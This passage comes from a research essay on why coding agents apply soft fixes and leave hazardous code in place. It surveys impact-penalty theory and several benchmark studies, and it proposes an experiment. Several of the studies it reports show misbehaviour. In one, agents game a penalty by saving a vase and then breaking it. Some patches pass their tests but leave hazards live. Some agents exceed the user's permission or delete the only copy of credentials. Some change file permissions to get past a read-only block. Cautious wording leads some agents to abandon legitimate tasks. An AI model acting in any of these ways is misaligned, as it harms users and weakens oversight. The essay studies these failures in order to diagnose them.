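The study's preferred baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either since it started or only at its latest step. A toy version of the debug endpoint illustrates the effect. Git has never tracked the file, and the endpoint has three possible states: the page is live, the route is commented out, or the handler is deleted.

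| What the agent does | States it can still reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 0 |
| Comments out the route | All three | 0 |
| Saves a copy, then deletes the handler | All three | 0 |
| Deletes the handler without a copy | Only "deleted" | 2/3 |

The penalty for doing nothing is zero because the actual state matches the baseline, so every difference in the sum is zero. This is true even if a stranger reads the customer records, since the stranger would also have read them in the baseline. Preventing the disclosure doesn't bring the penalty below zero, because the formula doesn't count improvements.

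A variant that counts gains as well as losses can be worse, because it may penalise the agent for preventing harm. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a vase was about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, several versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back to break. A coding agent would do the equivalent if it switched off the debug page, passed the test and then switched the page on again. The researchers eliminated this behaviour by resetting the baseline at every step, which left the agent no lasting difference from the baseline to cancel.

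Comparing the current state with the one the agent started from would give the agent a reason to prevent the disclosure, because it can't be undone once a stranger has read the records. But in another grid world, where a dish of sushi was moving toward a hungry customer, the same baseline led an agent using relative reachability to take the dish off the belt, because eating it was irreversible. The inaction baselines avoided this, since the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, but they also removed the agent's reason to prevent a leak.

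Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a problem with measuring damage against inaction. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object more broadly that inaction isn't always safe. They add that these penalties depend on people having already arranged the environment roughly as they want it. A debug page that somebody forgot to protect doesn't meet that condition, though a living room full of vases may.

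The defence of relative reachability is that the task reward, not the penalty, is meant to give an agent a reason to remove something. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will accept the penalty if the reward for the omelette is large enough. Similarly, an agent would delete the handler if the reward for ending the hazard were large enough.

The defence works if the reward distinguishes removal from a soft fix. If it doesn't, as in the hypothetical training task described earlier, the penalty alone determines which fix scores higher. The agent then comments out the route, which carries no penalty, because deleting an untracked file would carry a penalty of 2/3 of β. Reducing β shrinks the penalty but doesn't change which fix scores higher. It also weakens the protection against real damage, and Lindner and colleagues note that the range of useful values can be very small.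 They suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. Saving a copy of the file before deleting it removes the penalty without a better choice of β.

The formula shows that an agent can follow a precise preference for keeping states reachable and still have no reason to deal with a hazard that was there before it arrived. None of this shows how a commercial coding agent behaves, because the exact calculation is impractical for anything much more complex than a grid world, and a sentence in a prompt is not a reward function.

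### Expected losses at the debug endpoint

Whether a soft fix is worth its risk depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from real systems.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody needs the debug handler after it is deleted. Rebuilding it without a copy costs $50,000, while restoring it from a copy costs $500. A soft fix has a 40% chance of leaving the hazard live, perhaps because of a second route or a server with different settings. While the page is live, there is a 1% chance each day that someone exploits it, and the first exploitation costs $200,000.

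With *p* for the chance that deletion is wrong and *C* for the cost of that mistake, the expected loss from deletion is:

*p* × *C*

For the soft fix, let *q* be the chance that the hazard is still live, *h* the daily chance of exploitation, *t* the number of days until someone finishes the job, and *H* the cost of exploitation. The expected loss is:

*q* × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ] × *H*

The part in square brackets is the chance that someone exploits a live page at least once before anyone returns. Over 30 days, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

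| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the handler without a copy | 0.02 × $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Saves a copy, then deletes the handler | 0.02 × $500 | $10 |
| Applies a soft fix; nobody returns for 30 days | 0.4 × 0.26 × $200,000 | About $20,800 |
| Disables the page and gets an answer within one day | 0.4 × 0.01 × $200,000 | About $800 |
| Asks first, leaving the page up for one day | 0.01 × $200,000 | $2,000 |

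The soft fix that nobody revisits costs about 20 times as much as deletion without a copy and about 2,000 times as much as deletion with one. If the page stays live for 30 days, the expected loss is about $52,000. The soft fix therefore beats deletion without a copy only if its chance of failing is below about 2%, and it beats deletion with a copy only if it fails less than once in 5,000 attempts.

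The one-day case gives a rough estimate of option value. If the agent has no copy, the user's answer prevents an expected loss of $1,000. Disabling the page and waiting a day for that answer costs $800, so waiting is worthwhile. After about 30 hours, waiting costs more than the answer saves. If the agent has a copy, the answer saves only $10, so waiting is worthwhile for only about 18 minutes.

The calculation favours deletion by assuming that it always ends the danger. If nobody deploys the change, deleting the handler protects the public no better than commenting out the route. Deletion is safer only where the soft fix leaves a way in that deletion would close, such as a second route to the handler.

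It also slightly favours the soft fix. A soft fix that works takes the page offline, which breaks any monitoring script that relied on the page, just as deletion would. That adds a few dollars to the soft fix's expected loss.

#### When the cautious rule wins

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. The figures in the table are rounded and are again based on nobody returning for 30 days, unless another period is given.

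| What changes | Soft fix | Deletion without a copy | Deletion with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,800 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Someone finishes the job after one day | $800 | $1,000 | $10 |
| The soft fix fails once in 100 attempts | $520 | $1,000 | $10 |
| The daily chance of exploitation is 1 in 10,000 | $240 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Deletion is wrong half the time | $20,800 | $25,000 | $250 |
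| A wrong deletion without a copy costs $2 million | $20,800 | $40,000 | $10 |
| The soft fix fails once in 100 attempts, and the daily chance of exploitation is 1 in 10,000 | $6 | $1,000 | $10 |

Each change alone makes the soft fix better than deletion without a copy, and several describe ordinary situations. An agent can reduce the chance that the fix fails by requesting the page from outside after deployment and searching for other routes to it. A page on a closed internal network may have a very low chance of being exploited. If the thing the agent wants to delete isn't a hazard at all, as with PocketOS's storage volume, waiting does no harm and the cautious rule is clearly better.

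The soft fix beats deletion with a copy only in the last row, by $4, and the cost of breaking a monitoring script would reverse that result. The cautious rule is therefore strongest when the agent can't make a copy, can't make one quickly enough, or would create a new hazard by keeping one.

A defender of the rule could reply that agents shouldn't be doing this arithmetic. An agent that misjudges what to delete may also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong, and a simple rule protects the user from both errors. This is a good reason not to let an agent delete an only copy based on its own estimate, but a weaker reason to stop it from deleting a page after saving a copy. Even if someone were certain to need the page, restoring it would cost $500, less than the expected cost of disabling it and waiting a day for an answer. The agent can also misjudge whether a soft fix has worked, and the rule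 doesn't protect the user from that.

The advantage depends on being able to restore the copy. If one in 20 restorations fails and the user then has to pay the full $50,000, the expected loss from deletion rises from $10 to about $60.

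## How often models leave code that should be removed

There is little evidence on how often agents apply soft fixes to hazards, but researchers have measured something similar in ordinary code edits. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) study *deletion avoidance*, the tendency of models to keep code that an edit requires them to remove. They use the term to describe a model's edits, not its intentions. Their evidence comes from published bug fixes, a test that requires only deletion, and a small training experiment.

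### Bug fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and tests determine whether it works. Each task also includes the patch the project's developers wrote, so Ebrahimi and colleagues could check which of the developers' deletions each model had made.

They used published patches from GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE, all submitted between July and November 2025 and all produced with the same harness. They kept the tasks in which the developer had removed some code outside the tests and the five models had either all succeeded or all failed. That left 197 solved tasks and 57 failed ones. If *G* is the set of lines the developer deleted and *M* is the set the model deleted, the model's *deletion recall* on a task is:

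recall = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|

On solved tasks, average recall of the developer's deletions ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5, so patches that passed every test still left out about 28% to 35% of those deletions on average. On failed tasks, recall was 19.8% to 30.4%, although those tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to deletion.

On the solved tasks, the models usually removed everything the developer had removed, but when they didn't, they often left most of it. Median recall was 100% for all five models, so each model made all of the developer's deletions on at least half of these tasks. In the lowest quarter of tasks, recall was at most 39% for Opus 4.5 and at most 20% for Kimi-K2.

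Difficulty finding the code explains only part of why models leave it in place. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that should have been deleted and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but they removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. For more than a fifth of the lines, the model changed the surrounding code but left the line itself.

A line left in place isn't necessarily a mistake, because two correct fixes can delete different lines. The models also deleted lines the developers kept. On the solved tasks, between 66.2% and 74.3% of a model's deletions matched the developer's. These figures are close to the recall figures, which suggests the models may have deleted about as much code as the developers did, but partly in different places. So recall alone can't show that a model avoided deletion.

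### Guard-and-Go

Ebrahimi and colleagues next used a language model to sort 2,358 model-written patches, including failed ones, by what each did with the code the developer had removed.

| What the patch does | Share of all patches | Share of these that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or replaces most of that code | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Keeps the code and adds a condition or bypass around it | 29.0% | 72.2% |
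| Fixes the issue in some other way | 20.2% | 39.6% |

They call the middle pattern *Guard-and-Go*. It also made up 29.0% of the patches that passed, or 494 of 1,703.

In an invented example, a program reads its settings with Python's `eval`, which runs whatever text it receives as code. A user reports that the setting `true` crashes the program, because Python spells the word `True`.

```python
# Before
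def parse_setting(text):
    return eval(text)

# A fix that removes the old logic
def parse_setting(text):
    return json.loads(text)    # reads data, never runs it

# A Guard-and-Go fix
def parse_setting(text):
    if text in ("true", "false"):
        return text == "true"
    return eval(text)
```

Both fixes stop the reported crash, and a test that uses `true` will pass with either one. But the Guard-and-Go version still sends every other setting to `eval`, so anyone who can change a setting can run code on the machine.

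In the most common form of Guard-and-Go in the study, a new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for everything else. This form accounted for 221 of the 550 patches that the researchers' labelling model could assign to a form. Only ten belonged to the form in which the old code can no longer run. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels against the code and agreed with them, but did not check whether the patches were correct. Most of the tasks were ordinary programming problems, so the 29.0% figure is not an estimate of how often agents leave hazards active.

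Guarding code can take more work than deleting it. The passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's patch in 61.1% of cases, ranging from 33.0% for Opus 4.5 to 97.8% for GLM-4.6.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, give a more favourable picture of agents' patches. They undid each block of changes separately in 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, then reran the tests to see whether the patch still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did. The agents' average was 2.3 percentage points better than the developers' when the researchers used only the tests to judge what was needed, but 4.5 points worse when they also compared how the code behaved on other inputs.

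The two studies are compatible because Goel and colleagues graded only the changes in each patch. An agent can therefore write almost no unnecessary code and still leave in old code that should be removed. In the `eval` example, undoing the guard would bring back the crash, so the guard would count as needed. The call to `eval` would not be graded, because the patch never touched it.

### Adding a test for the deletion

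Ordinary tests check what a program does, so they can miss leftover code. To see how much this affects the scores, Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check to each of 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks and had four newer models attempt them. The check fails if a particular piece of code that the developer removed is still there.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the deletion check |
|---|---|---|
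| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| All four | 63.2% | 41.9% |

Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 29 had kept code that should have been removed. The newer models still do this, but the drop of 21.3 points would probably be smaller on a typical set of tasks. The researchers started with tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. They then dropped 24 of the 63 usable tasks because an existing test already covered the deletion. This left tasks whose original tests were especially likely to miss code that should have been removed.

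The new checks can also reject a good patch. They compare the text of the source code without running it, so a patch that leaves the code in place fails even if there is a sound reason to keep the code or the patch makes it unreachable. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that another repair might keep the code and still meet the original requirements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* similarly criticizes tests from pull requests, which can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change.

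### When deletion is the whole task

A model fixing a bug has to find the fault and usually write new code, and it could fail at either before it gets to the deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks in which the only correct edit is a deletion. The model receives one complete file and a short request to remove something from it. A program compares the result with the edit a developer actually made. Commenting out the code, disabling it, or removing unrelated code counts as a failure.

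Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% of the tasks correct. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.0%, the best open-weight models got 65% to 67%, and Qwen3-30B came last with 18.0%. Nine tasks were solved by all 12 models, and 19 were solved by none.

These tasks were deliberately hard. The researchers found 79,074 edits that only deleted lines, ranked them by file length, number of lines deleted and how scattered the deletions were, and kept the hardest. A typical task requires the model to delete 34 lines, in four separate places, from a file of about 1,550. Deleting the debug handler and its route is far simpler, so a failure rate of one in five on these tasks is weak evidence of how often models would fail to do that.

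In 69.8% of the failures, some of the target code remained. The study's breakdown implies that about a quarter of all failures were partial removals and another quarter were edits that added something but kept the target, much like Guard-and-Go. Simply commenting out the code seems to have been less common. It appears to fall into a residual category, along with outputs that changed nothing or had broken syntax, which made up between 0% and 13% of each model's failures. When asked directly to delete code, models more often miss some of it than disable it.

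#### Four levels of prompting

Five of the models also attempted the tasks with progressively more help. Each level includes everything from the levels before it:

1. The ordinary request to remove something.
2. An explicit instruction to remove it completely, without guards, comments, disabled branches, fallbacks or other workarounds.
3. The names of the functions or regions that contain the code.
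4. The exact lines to delete, with an instruction to preserve everything else.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. Opus 4.8's figures cover only the 173 tasks with usable results at every level, because technical failures affected the rest.

| Model | Ordinary request | Explicit instruction | Regions | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
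| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

The explicit instruction forbidding workarounds changed success by between −2.5 and +2.5 points, and three of the five models left code behind slightly more often with it. Giving the models the exact lines to delete raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points over the ordinary request. If the models had mainly been choosing a workaround over a deletion, forbidding workarounds should have helped more than it did. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly didn't know where the deletion should end.

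Even when the models were given the exact lines to remove, Qwen3-235B left some of the code in 17.5% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol left code in only 3.0%, but in another 16.5% it removed all of the target code and then made a change it should not have made.

The experiment tests how a rule against soft fixes affects models that have already been asked to delete code. It doesn't test guidance to prefer reversible actions, because none of the four levels includes it. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requests and was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness. The models may also have seen the finished versions of some files in training, since the files come from very popular projects.

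#### Training a model to delete

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training was the same except that one version's data included 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the training text.

| Result on CanItDelete | Without the examples | With the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Some of the code still there | 80.4% | 66.5% |
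| All of the code gone, but the edit is wrong in another way | 13.1% | 19.8% |

About half of the improvement in completeness led to correct edits, and the other half led to new mistakes. Over-deletion rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. The training also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.4% to 30.7%, although the training examples weren't designed for that benchmark. It made almost no difference on EditBench, a test of general editing.

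This shows that a fairly small amount of training can change how much a model deletes. It is weak evidence about the largest models because the researchers trained only one small model and reported averages of three test runs without showing how much the runs varied.

### Whether anyone asks for the removal

Every CanItDelete task asks for a deletion, but a user who reports a fault may not mention one. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *RepoClean*. They restored code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects to newer versions of those projects, and kept 200 cases in which it made existing tests fail. The projects had worked without that code, so deleting it is a valid fix. This design avoids the doubt about whether the developer's deletion was necessary.

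The agents had to find and remove the old code across a whole project, on average 257 lines in about 16 files. GPT-6 Astra did best but passed every test in only 23.0% of cases. It removed 76.2% of the old lines on average. Unwillingness to delete anything can't explain most failures, because only 2.1% of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs ended with no deletions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B hit the 60-minute time limit in most of their unsuccessful runs.

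In one failed case, the correct fix was to delete an obsolete method for saving an object's state. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept the method and wrote a second one to restore the saved state, adding code to support something the project didn't need.

Yuan and colleagues then gave three models the same 40 tasks with two requests, one to clean up old code and the other only to repair whatever was broken. In the table, "tests repaired" is the average share of failing test files that passed afterwards, and any run that broke a passing test file scores zero.

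| Model | Old lines removed: cleanup request | Old lines removed: repair request | Tests repaired: cleanup request | Tests repaired: repair request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

When given the repair request, the models removed about half as much of the old code but repaired almost as many tests, so the test results alone would hardly show the difference. An agent that leaves harmless old code after a repair request has arguably done what the user wanted, but leaving code behind matters more if that code is a second route to a debug page.

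In CanItDelete, an explicit instruction to delete made almost no difference, but the ordinary request already asked for a removal, and the explicit version only added a ban on workarounds. In RepoClean, by contrast, only one of the two groups of agents was asked to remove old code. Together, the studies suggest that telling an agent that something should be removed helps a great deal, and that also forbidding the alternatives adds much less. An instruction like "Close the security hole" is closer to the repair request.

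Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, found a similar gap with older models. They gave agents 100 large restructuring tasks from real projects and checked whether the agents had removed the old code patterns and added the new ones. With detailed instructions, the best agent scored 69.6%. When the instructions named only a general area to improve, every agent scored below 8%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which compares the agent's work with the change a developer chose, even though other changes might have been just as good.

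Agents can do well at removing old code when they have a specific target and the surrounding system helps them. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, built an agent system to remove stale feature flags. According to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), it produced usable pull requests for 45 of 50 flags, at an average cost of $4.79 each. The system looks up each flag's current state on the live platform, runs fixed checks on the result and includes a human checkpoint. Its success therefore doesn't show what a general coding agent would do with an old flag it came across.

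### Retained code in real projects

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) finds that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

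The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. METR did not count retained code separately, so its result shows that patches can pass tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers, but not how many were rejected for keeping code that should have been removed. The newest model studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, which human contributors normally do.

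Maintainers may favor patches that delete more code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the patches that maintainers merged and 15% in those they rejected. The difference remained when the researchers compared patches by the same agent or in the same project. This is only a correlation, and a patch that replaces slow code may be better for reasons other than the deletion.

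*What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers eventually delete a notable portion of AI-generated code, but have to read it first. That burden comes from agents adding too much code, however, and a reviewer who reads only the changes may never see old code that the agent left alone.

There is less evidence on whether agents delete less than people do in everyday work. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that the odds of a pull request deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had helped. Tests are a special case because keeping them is often right. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of changes.

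The largest figures come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code and examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 with GitKraken, another software company. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that changes that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% over that period, while code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause rose by 47%. Both trends are consistent with a habit of working around old code, but the 74% figure doesn't separate removals from updates. Only about a quarter of all commits were AI-assisted, so we can't tell from these figures how much of either change came from agents.

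## Whether cautious guidance causes soft fixes

These studies measure how much code the models leave behind but don't show why. One suspected cause is guidance like Anthropic's, under which an agent may edit freely but has to ask before deleting a file. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same hazard with and without the cautious wording, then checking whether the hazard was still live. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

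Taking out the wording would also test only the prompt, because any caution that a model learned in training would remain.

### Experiments with related wording

A few lines of text can change which files an agent deletes. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents two versions of ordinary tasks, such as tidying a folder, that differed only in whether they included a block setting out what the user had consented to. Claude Code never exceeded the user's permission with the block, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. In one task, the folder contained two junk files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Agents in three of the four products tested deleted the settings file along with the junk.

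That experiment varied wording about permission, not reversibility, and measured only whether agents did too much. Its verdicts did not depend on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that left a hazard in place would not be marked down.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured the downside of caution more directly by adding an instruction to prioritise restraint. On legitimate tasks with no warning in them, completion fell from 98% to 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 88% to 71% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the 51 tasks was run once per condition, so DeepSeek's drop is about four tasks. The instruction also made all three models more likely to abandon a task after reading a false warning. These scores count failures to complete a task and don't show whether any agent chose a milder action instead.

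The largest effects come from wording that makes agents less careful. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, where they faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took an irreversible action without the necessary question or check in less than 1% of episodes. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

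The agents applied an instruction meant for minor chores in situations where it no longer made sense. They also often broadened it when they wrote it down. The researchers rated 93% of 599 notes as giving wider permission than the user had given. If cautious guidance causes soft fixes, agents would be making a similar error in the other direction, by applying caution meant for valuable data to hazards. The experiment makes that error more believable, but an agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily apply more soft fixes.

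### Other explanations

People tend to solve problems by adding things. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) summarises experiments that Adams and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, in which people stabilised a Lego structure, made a grid symmetrical or rewrote a summary. They often added something even when removing something would have been simpler and taken fewer steps. This preference was stronger when people were asked to improve a design than when they were asked to make it worse.

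Santagata and De Nobili then gave language models similar puzzles. In one, a model had to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, the same height with as few pieces as possible. Adding a brick to the shorter tower works as well as taking one from the taller tower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76.38% of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98.10% of the time, so not every model preferred adding. Nothing in the puzzle was dangerous or hard to undo, so caution is an unlikely explanation for the additions.

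These are old models, and a one-sentence puzzle is a poor proxy for work on a large project. A bias towards adding would also explain some soft fixes better than others. It would help explain why an agent wraps old code in a new condition, but not why it renames a file or turns off a flag, since those changes add almost nothing.

An agent may also leave code in place because it can't tell where the deletion should end. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded this about models whose prompts didn't mention reversibility. Tests that don't check for removal are another possible cause, since an agent that stops when the tests pass has no reason to look for leftovers. Training could have a similar effect if it rewards preserving users' work, as OpenAI's did for Codex, but doesn't reward correct deletions.

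Each explanation gives a different answer to what would reduce soft fixes.

| Explanation | What happens to soft fixes if someone removes the cautious wording | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording in the prompt | They become less common | Removing or changing the wording |
| Bias towards adding | Little change | Asking outright for a removal |
| Uncertainty about where the deletion ends | Little change | Naming the exact lines or files |
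| Tests that never check removal | Little change | A test that fails while the hazard is live |
| Reward for preserving users' work | Little change, because the model has already learned the habit | Training on tasks in which deletion is correct |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. An agent that isn't sure how much a deletion will remove has more reason to heed a warning about deleting things, so the wording of the guidance might matter only on hard tasks.

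### Agents that delete too readily

There is also evidence that agents aren't very reluctant to delete. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Laura Wynter had Claude Code repair pull requests with nobody watching, and the agents often got rid of a defect by removing the whole feature. Many of the defects broke a project rule, for example by making data-layer code depend on a web route, so the right repair was to rewrite the offending code.

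The table shows how many of each model's 125 runs ended with the agent removing a newly added file. The counts include runs in which the agent emptied a new file or reversed a rename that was the point of the pull request.

| Model | Agent working alone | With an external checker, deletion check off | With an external checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
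| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in more than a third of its runs when it worked alone. It also removed the feature in five of 25 runs on pull requests with nothing wrong with them. Anthropic's care passage lists deleting files among the actions to confirm, and nobody was there to confirm them. If such wording strongly discouraged deletion, Fable should have removed the feature much less often.

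Wynter doesn't report the agent's system prompt and didn't vary it. The agents may not have received the care passage, or it may have kept them from deleting even more. The task also made deletion attractive, because removing the new file literally satisfied the instruction to fix any problems that the pull request had introduced. The agents had no tools to compile the code or run tests, so they couldn't easily check a rewrite. Git still held the deleted files in the branch's history, so they could be restored.

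The results are therefore evidence against a general reluctance to delete, but they don't show whether agents hesitate to delete an old handler that somebody might need. Wynter's agents also removed something the user wanted, which is the opposite mistake from a soft fix, where the agent leaves in place something the user wants gone.

The deletion check is more useful evidence that guidance can change this behaviour. When the checker reported a missing file as a problem, removals fell sharply for all three models. However, this feedback was about a particular file, so it was more specific than a general warning in a system prompt. Keeping the file was also correct in this case, but the same feedback would presumably have encouraged the agents to keep a hazardous file too.

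The check covered only whole files. In 21 repairs to Python projects, the agent kept the file but deleted the validation code that was the purpose of the change. The check was on in eight of those repairs.

Wynter's company, CodeAssure Labs, sells the checker. That conflict of interest matters more for the comparison with and without the deletion check than for the results from agents working alone, because a separate scorer judged the results. But Wynter's team also built the scorer, and nobody has done a blinded audit of the final changes.

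### Gates in unattended runs

In an earlier study by Wynter, agents couldn't delete files because deletion required interactive approval and the runs were unattended. They had to repair the code instead, and with the same checker they succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases. She suggests the approval requirement may explain part of the difference between her two studies, but she didn't test this. The earlier study also used different changes and an earlier Sonnet model, and ran each change only once.

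If her explanation is right, a confirmation gate works as a ban on deletion when nobody is there to approve it. The ban helped in her study because deletion was the wrong repair. But the debug endpoint should be deleted, and there the same ban could lead the agent to choose a soft fix even if the prompt encouraged deletion. A developer who found commented-out routes after an unattended overnight run could rewrite the prompt several times without fixing the cause, which would be in the permission settings.

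Some agents try to get around a block instead. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents on a task that required editing a file, then made the file read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely of three models to bypass the protection, for example by changing the file's permissions. When the project's CLAUDE.md file explicitly prohibited this, Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. A written rule can therefore stop some models that a technical block alone does not.

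The surrounding product can also matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the user's permission in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product it ran in. The lowest rates for any model came from OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is good evidence that such a design prevents overreach, but not that hazards get removed, because an agent waiting for an answer counts as well behaved no matter how long it waits.

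### An experiment to settle the question

Models leave code in place even without cautious wording, so the wording is probably not the main reason they do it. It could still lead an agent to keep the code when it would need to ask before deleting and nobody is available to answer. An experiment could test this by giving agents a project with a hazard, asking them to "close the security hole", and varying three conditions.

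| Condition | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A passage that favours reversible actions and requires confirmation for deletion | A neutral passage of the same length |
| Target | Git holds the latest version | The project has the only copy, and Git has never tracked it |
| Person | A simulated user answers questions at once | Nobody answers, and the prompt makes this clear |

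That gives eight combinations. Researchers could take the cautious passage from *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a published agent prompt that closely matches Claude Code's. The rest of the prompt and the agent's permissions should stay the same in every run. Every agent should be technically able to delete the target, because otherwise a gate could cause soft fixes that the researchers attribute to the wording. The simulated user should approve any sensible deletion the agent proposes.

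Before the trials, the researchers should delete and restore each recoverable target to confirm that recovery works. Labeling a target recoverable isn't enough. The classifier built by Waghmare and Sufi, for example, doesn't create backups or run recovery commands, and relies on whoever deploys it to supply them. The researchers should count it as a success if an agent saves a copy of an untracked handler and then deletes the original.

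Many of the tasks need a hazard that survives the obvious soft fix, such as a debug page with a second route. The researchers could check this by scripting two fixes, one that comments out the first route and one that removes the handler, and keeping the task only if the page is still reachable after the first fix but not after the second. Qu and colleagues screened their tasks similarly, with scripted cautious and reckless agents. Other tasks should have a soft fix that works, or the experiment would exaggerate how dangerous soft fixes are.

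Each run would receive three scores:

- **Live hazard:** whether an outside tester can still run, read or use the hazard after the researchers deploy the agent's changes.
- **Lost data:** whether anything the user needed is missing and can't be restored. Each project should include useful files near the hazard, so that careless deletion has a cost.
- **Accuracy of the report:** whether the agent's closing message matches the state of the system. A soft fix would pass if the agent reported it as one.

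The researchers should also record what the agent did, especially whether it applied a soft fix or just stopped. Xiao's results suggest that cautious wording could make agents stop more often, which leaves the hazard live for a different reason.

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Cautious wording increases soft fixes for both kinds of target | The wording causes soft fixes, and agents react to deletion whether or not they could undo it |
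| It increases them only when the target is unrecoverable | Agents take recoverability into account, as the wording asks |
| It increases them only when nobody can answer | Agents use soft fixes to avoid stopping for confirmation |
| It makes no difference | The cause is elsewhere, possibly in training |
| It increases live hazards and reduces lost data | The wording has a real benefit, which developers would have to weigh against the harm |

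In a fourth condition, the user could explicitly ask the agent to delete the handler. This would show whether cautious wording matters only when the user hasn't mentioned deletion. *SNARE* (2026), another test of agents that exceed their instructions, includes scenarios in which the user gives explicit permission, gives none or expressly denies it.

The experiment could be fairly small if the effect is large. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates of soft fixes with cautious and neutral wording. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed with each wording is about:

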